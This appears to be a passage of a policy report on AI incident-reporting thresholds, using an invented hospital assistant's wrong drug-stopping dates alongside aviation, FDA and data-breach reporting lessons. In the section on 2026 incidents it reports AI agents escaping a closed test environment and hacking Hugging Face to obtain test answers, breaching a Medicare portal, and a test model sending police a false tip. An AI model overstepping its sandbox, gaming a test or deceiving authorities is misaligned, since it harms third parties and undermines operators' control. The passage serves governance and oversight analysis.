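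The two studies use different tests, so their results are not interchangeable. *Whose Risks Count?* counts a match when a company's filing disclosed the relevant type of risk, even if the filing did not describe the incident. It notes that a stricter text comparison would find fewer matches. It also cannot tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or the company kept the cost quiet.

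Filings are an especially poor source of information about harm spread across many customers, because a loss appears in a company's accounts only if the company bears it. The invented tax advice that cost users $2.4 million in total might cost the company nothing unless the users sued.

### Separating reporting, use and risk

All these records share a problem when someone tries to read a trend from them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents combines at least three factors: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much people use the system (the exposure), and how often each use does harm. In the simplest case, the number of reports is these three factors multiplied together:

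reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

An invented assistant shows how misleading the total can be.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmful errors per 1,000 uses | 2 | 1.25 |
| Harmful errors | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Share reported | 1% | 1.6% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

Reports doubled even though each use became 37.5% less risky, because twice as many people used the assistant and they became more likely to report its errors. Dividing reports by uses gives 20 reports per million uses in both years, which makes the risk look unchanged. To see that the risk fell, an analyst also needs to know that the share of errors reported rose. Although each use was safer, the total number of harmful errors rose by 500, which matters to the people affected.

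Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The hospital could ask, "Among patients on blood thinners whose discharge summary the assistant drafted, how many receive a wrong stopping date every six months?" To answer it, the hospital must decide whether to count a date that the pharmacist corrects.

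The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a crash registry. The next best is an estimate from several partial sources, followed by a range from experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they cannot agree, the analyst should give no estimate. News databases mainly provide a lower limit, since the true harm cannot be less than what people have recorded.

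The two trends together lead to one of four categories. The descriptions here simplify the treatment of flat trends.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating: safeguards seem to work, so keep monitoring | Receding: extra action may be unnecessary |

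The invented assistant's trend is "mitigating", but an analyst would rarely know the figures so exactly. The framework expresses uncertainty as a factor, so an estimate of 2,000 harmful errors with a factor of 3 means the true number probably lies between about 670 and 6,000. If both years' harm estimates are that uncertain and the number of uses is known exactly, the framework gives about a 70% chance that the trend is mitigating and a 26% chance that it is escalating, with the rest too close to call. A regulator who saw only "mitigating" would be too confident in that label.

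The framework's test case shows how much one source can change a count. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, self-harm when US users seek support. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching records for 2024, with one harm each. For 2025 it found 12 records, which it estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of these described individual people, but nearly all the increase in estimated harms came from records that covered many conversations, including one about an OpenAI statement on its users. The harms could have been just as common before that statement without appearing in the count.

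Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a constant reporting bias cancels out. If people report 1% of harms in both years, a doubling of reports means a doubling of harm. The assumption that the reporting rate stays constant is weakest for plausible errors, because a better model may make fewer errors but ones that are harder to notice. If the number of harmful errors halves and readers become only a quarter as likely to notice and report each one, reports will fall to an eighth of their previous level, overstating the improvement.

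An organization can estimate its own reporting share by using OIG's method on a smaller scale. It checks a random sample of outputs against the source documents, then looks up how many of the errors were already in its incident system. If the sample contains 60 errors and staff had reported three of them, the share is about 5%, and each report represents roughly 20 errors of that kind. The organization has to repeat the check after changing the model or the reporting form, since either change can affect the share.

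## How the reporting threshold changes what organizations learn

If the hospital in the invented example has to report only hospital admissions, one of its 60 wrong stopping dates qualifies, the one that led to the bleed. Suppose staff report half of such admissions. The hospital then has an even chance of learning nothing. If staff can report any error, all 60 dates qualify, and even if they report only one in 20, the chance of at least one report is about 95%. (The chance that all 60 go unreported is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%.)

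The table adds two thresholds in between.

| What staff can report | Qualifying events | Assumed share reported | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Any extra care, including blood tests | 3 | 20% | 49% |
| Any error that reached the patient | 15 | 10% | 79% |
| Any error | 60 | 5% | 95% |

The assumed reporting shares fall because people have less reason to report an event that did little or no harm. Lowering the threshold from admissions to all extra care gains nothing here, because the two additional events don't make up for the lower share.

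A low threshold can also give an earlier warning. The patients should have stopped the drug after three months, so a wrong date could not cause a bleed before the fourth month of treatment. But the errors began in the first week, at about two a week. If staff report one in 20 errors, there is an even chance of a first report within seven weeks.

These figures assume that staff decide independently whether to report each error, which is unrealistic. One pharmacist corrected 45 of the dates and may report all of them or none. If there is a 5% chance that this pharmacist reports corrections, and the other 15 dates remain independent, the chance of at least one report drops from 95% to 56%. It drops to 19% if nobody noticed the 12 dates that reached patients without injuring them, because even with a low threshold, staff can't report errors they don't see.

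A low threshold also lets in reports of other errors. If 3,600 of the 12,000 summaries contain some other error, and staff also report one in 20 of those, the hospital receives about 180 other reports along with the three about wrong dates. An analyst then has to notice that those three are related.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington Dulles Airport hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had understood their approach clearance as permission to descend early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

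The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts confidential reports of errors and close calls. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls it the gold standard for voluntary reporting and gives several reasons for its success. NASA, which runs the system, has no power to punish airlines or pilots. It removes identifying details from reports, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, some with information that was not available from any other source.

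This is good evidence that a low threshold combined with protection for reporters can produce information. It is weaker evidence that the reports prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

A low reporting threshold does not ensure that organizations take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential program for close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

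Reports of visible events are easier to collect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike often leaves a dent or bird remains on the aircraft, which several groups of people may see. A wrong date in a discharge summary leaves no comparable evidence.

### More errors or more reports

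When an organization lowers its reporting threshold or stops punishing people who report, the number of known errors usually rises, which can look like a decline in safety. The FAA faced this problem after it introduced a program in 2008 that let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. Recorded operational errors, in which controllers let aircraft get too close together, rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010.

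The FAA attributed the rise mainly to better reporting. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general was not convinced, because errors had also risen by 39% at the centers that control aircraft between airports. Software had automatically detected errors at those centers for years, so a greater willingness to report could not easily explain the increase there.

If errors had risen by 39% everywhere, the total would have reached about 1,715, and better reporting would explain only about 170 additional errors. That assumption may be wrong, since airport controllers do different work, but even this rough estimate required the automatic count. A hospital that opens a new channel for AI errors also needs a second count, such as a monthly check of randomly chosen summaries.

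### Summaries outside public view

The FDA's medical device reporting had a different kind of threshold, between what the regulator received and what the public could see. For about two decades, the agency let some manufacturers submit summaries of well-known problems instead of separate reports. These "alternative summary reports" saved time for both the agency and the manufacturers, but they did not appear in the FDA's public database.

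In 2019 the US news service Kaiser Health News reported that manufacturers had submitted at least 1.1 million incidents in this way since 2016. The devices included surgical staplers, which close wounds and seal tissue inside the body. The public database contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the database before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled about how often they failed.

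The FDA ended the program that year and published the old data, which covered more than 5 million incidents. It later moved surgical staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class. The quarterly malfunction summaries it now accepts do appear in the public database.

Grouping the reports was reasonable, since an analyst learns little from reading the ten-thousandth description of the same malfunction. The damage came from not making the groups and their totals public. A hospital could make the same mistake with the wrong dates by filing one report that describes the pattern but omits the number 60, or by telling the supplier but no other hospital that used the assistant.

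### Closing a loophole

Data breach laws are a rare case in which researchers could compare outcomes as well as reports. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. According to a 2023 study by Kesari, cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key, even though the key made the data readable. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

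Kesari also found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general. One explanation is that companies took more care once they had to admit failures. Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, though, because many people never find out how a thief got their details.

A vague threshold can produce a similar loophole. When US rules did not specify clearly which safety defect documents car manufacturers had to hand over, some denied that a problem was a defect or that it affected safety. One later voluntarily recalled its cars over the issues the regulator had identified. Under a rule that requires reports of "significant" AI errors, a supplier could make the same argument by describing a wrong stopping date as a formatting problem.

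### AI incidents below the threshold in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested the new AI reporting laws. Most involved AI agents acting outside their instructions rather than plausible but wrong outputs, but they show what a high reporting threshold leaves out.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in a closed environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

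At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agency added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

While California was drafting the law, amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the final four categories require harm, and that the fourth, deception by a model, requires several conditions to be met at once. They object that a company may have to investigate an event to find out whether it meets these conditions, when the purpose of a report is to produce that information.

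OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) consider it unclear whether the breach was reportable, because it arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. They report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. So even in the EU, the regulator received a report but did not learn enough from it.

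The public learned about the breach mainly because both companies chose to publish accounts of it. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers soon afterward identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A report can reveal more than the incident it describes if it prompts other organizations to search their own records.

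But voluntary disclosure has limits. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but it let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only for the period from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. When another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month before telling the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta.

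One case comes closer to a plausible error. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, more than two months after they received it. A threshold that depends on the developer's awareness could not have shortened the delay before Anthropic detected the tip.

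In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a broader, voluntary set of definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. A control near miss presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies recommend scoring the severity of both.

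The Hugging Face breach would clearly be a control incident under this definition. The hospital's wrong dates would not, because the assistant was doing what the hospital had asked, only incorrectly. A definition that drops the harm requirement still excludes ordinary plausible errors if it requires a model to break its limits.

### ECRI's request for near misses

In August 2026 the US patient safety organization ECRI opened its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors, incorrect outputs and near misses. The network has collected reports about medical devices and technology since 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can now report a suspected AI error even if someone caught it before it reached a patient, so all 45 dates that the pharmacist corrected would qualify.

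ECRI's reporting channel is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report and tells the person who sent it what it found. If it identifies a wider risk, it warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. As in the aviation system, the organization that receives the reports is not a regulator, and people who report get something in return.

ECRI also published a survey of 124 people, most responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and doesn't measure how often the tools were used, so it cannot provide an error rate. The 35% who were unsure matter for the design of the reporting channel, because people who cannot tell whether an output was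 wrong are unlikely to report it under any threshold.

### Whether near misses share causes with harm

The usual argument for collecting near misses is that they have the same causes as harm but are much more common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. It also cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. An organization that collected reports only of major harm would learn from very few of these incidents.

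In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf directly compared accidents and near misses on British railways and found qualified support for the idea that the two share causes. But a low rate of minor events can also give false reassurance about major ones. Worker injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery were improving before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips and falls have little to do with the causes of an explosion, but an independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken low injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

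The argument for shared causes seems strong for the hospital's wrong dates. The same fault produced the date that led to the bleed and the 45 that the pharmacist corrected. What followed each error depended on who read the summary and how the patient responded. Fixing the fault would prevent both the harmful date and the corrected ones.

Near-miss reports are weaker evidence when a hospital uses them to compare different kinds of error. Suppose an assistant writes 100 wrong doses and leaves out 100 necessary drugs, and pharmacists catch 90 of the wrong doses but only five of the omissions. Near-miss reports would make wrong doses look 18 times as common as omissions, although 95 omissions and only ten wrong doses reached patients. Because near misses overrepresent the errors that existing safeguards catch, they are poor evidence of which fault does the most harm, even though they are good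 evidence that a fault exists.

### Volume, blame and follow-up

Analysts can read only so many reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that as AI systems grow, people may struggle to review all the alerts that automatic monitors produce. Complaints about a product's price or speed can also crowd out safety reports. These are reasons to keep reports short and sort them well, not to restrict reporting to deaths and hospital admissions. In the hospital example, the difficulty was connecting three reports among about 180. A search by product and type of error could find them in seconds if the form recorded both.

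Fear of blame may suppress more reports than the threshold does. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) lists failure to recognize and report harm fifth among the year's main patient safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. ECRI found that this culture discourages staff from reporting near misses as well, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* adds that fear of reprisals persists even when reports are anonymous, and that a lack of confidentiality can change the kinds of events people report.

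A clinician usually approves AI text, so a doctor who reports a wrong date in a summary they signed is also admitting to having missed it. A pharmacist has less to fear personally but may not want to embarrass the doctor. Both might be more willing to report if the form put questions about the assistant's output before the question of who approved it.

Companies face a larger version of the same problem. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, helps prevent the next incident but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it. The breach fell below the state's own reporting threshold, so a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that voluntary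 disclosure carries a risk. But protecting every company that reports would let a careless developer avoid responsibility by filing a form.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* argues that learning and accountability often require different designs, so one system rarely achieves both. An organization can run two channels, as aviation does. A regulator receives mandatory reports of serious harm, and a body without enforcement powers receives voluntary reports of everything else.

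The channel also has to be close to the people who notice errors. Among consumers in a European Commission poll who reported a problem with a product, 81% went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Users of an AI assistant will probably complain to the company whose name appears on the screen, and that company then has to pass the report on to the model's developer.

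Even a well-placed reporting channel achieves nothing if nobody uses the reports. Most of the captured hospital events that the US inspector general could follow up had led to no investigation. Lowering a threshold without adding analysts could make this worse and also reduce future reporting, because people who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to send another. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix a failure, checking whether they did so, and sharing the lessons with other developers. The recommendations concern the most advanced models, but a hospital group could apply the same requirements to its suppliers.

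### Designs for reporting below the serious level

Organizations have at least four ways to collect information about less serious errors without fully investigating each one. The table applies them to the hospital's wrong dates.

| Design | What the hospital would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | File a full report on the bleed and a short entry for each other date that staff notice | Depends on staff noticing errors |
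| Grouped reports | File one report on the pattern, with the number of wrong dates and summaries | Somebody must recognize the pattern |
| Trend trigger | Report when the error rate rises above an expected level | Needs a reliable baseline and a consistent count |
| Routine sampling | Check some summaries against charts even if nobody has complained | Takes staff time and can miss rare errors |

Arnold and Llerena propose a version of the two-tier design. The law can cover a wide range of events when reports require little work, and reserve demanding disclosures for a narrower set. The hospital's short entry might contain only the wrong text, the correct text, the product's version and a link to the summary. A pharmacist is more likely to report a corrected date if doing so means filling in four fields instead of a full incident form.

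GovAI would go further and make near-miss reports mandatory for developers. That could work for events that leave logs, such as an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, because an inspector could check the logs. The rule would be hard to enforce when one pharmacist corrects a wrong date, because nobody else may know about the correction. For such errors, making reporting easy and safe will probably achieve more than requiring it.

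Grouping keeps the number of reports manageable, but the hospital has to decide when several errors become a group. Waiting for three similar reports means it may miss a repeated error. If staff independently report one wrong date in 20, the hospital has a 95% chance of receiving at least one report about the 60 dates but only a 58% chance of receiving at least three. It could instead check a few dozen other summaries for the same error after the first report and group any cases it finds, much as the AI Incident Database attaches variants to an incident.

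A trend trigger depends even more on the quality of the count. In the earlier case, the supplier considered 24 wrong dates foreseeable and the audit found 60. If staff report one in 20, the hospital should expect 1.2 reports at the foreseeable rate and three at the actual rate. Three or more reports would occur about 12% of the time even if the error rate had not risen, so they would be weak evidence of a problem. The audit's count is much stronger evidence. A hospital should therefore apply the EU's trend rule, or any similar one, to errors found by regular checks rather than to staff reports.

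Routine sampling is the only one of the four designs that doesn't depend on somebody noticing an error first. The number of summaries to review depends on which ones the hospital samples. If one summary in 200 has a wrong date, a reviewer has to check about 600 randomly chosen summaries for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At 20 a week, that takes 30 weeks, about as long as the hospital's audit took to find the problem. But if 2,400 of the summaries are for patients on blood thinners and the reviewer samples only those, about 120 are enough, which takes six weeks at the same pace.

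To target its sampling, the hospital needs to know which errors to look for, and it can learn this from a near-miss report. If the pharmacist had reported one corrected date in the second week, the hospital could have started checking summaries for patients on blood thinners immediately. At 20 summaries a week, it would probably have found the pattern by the end of the second month, before any of the wrong dates could have caused a bleed. Reviewers who sample summaries can also find the omissions that near-miss reports tend to leave out, provided they start from the chart.

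Sampling can also uncover injuries that a company then has to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine some of their reports so that they are not penalized for looking for problems. GovAI recommends pilot programs that offer legal protection for candid, early reports. For plausible errors, such protection should probably depend on regular checks and published totals. Otherwise a supplier could report the few errors it happened to hear about and get the same protection as one that had checked thousands of outputs.
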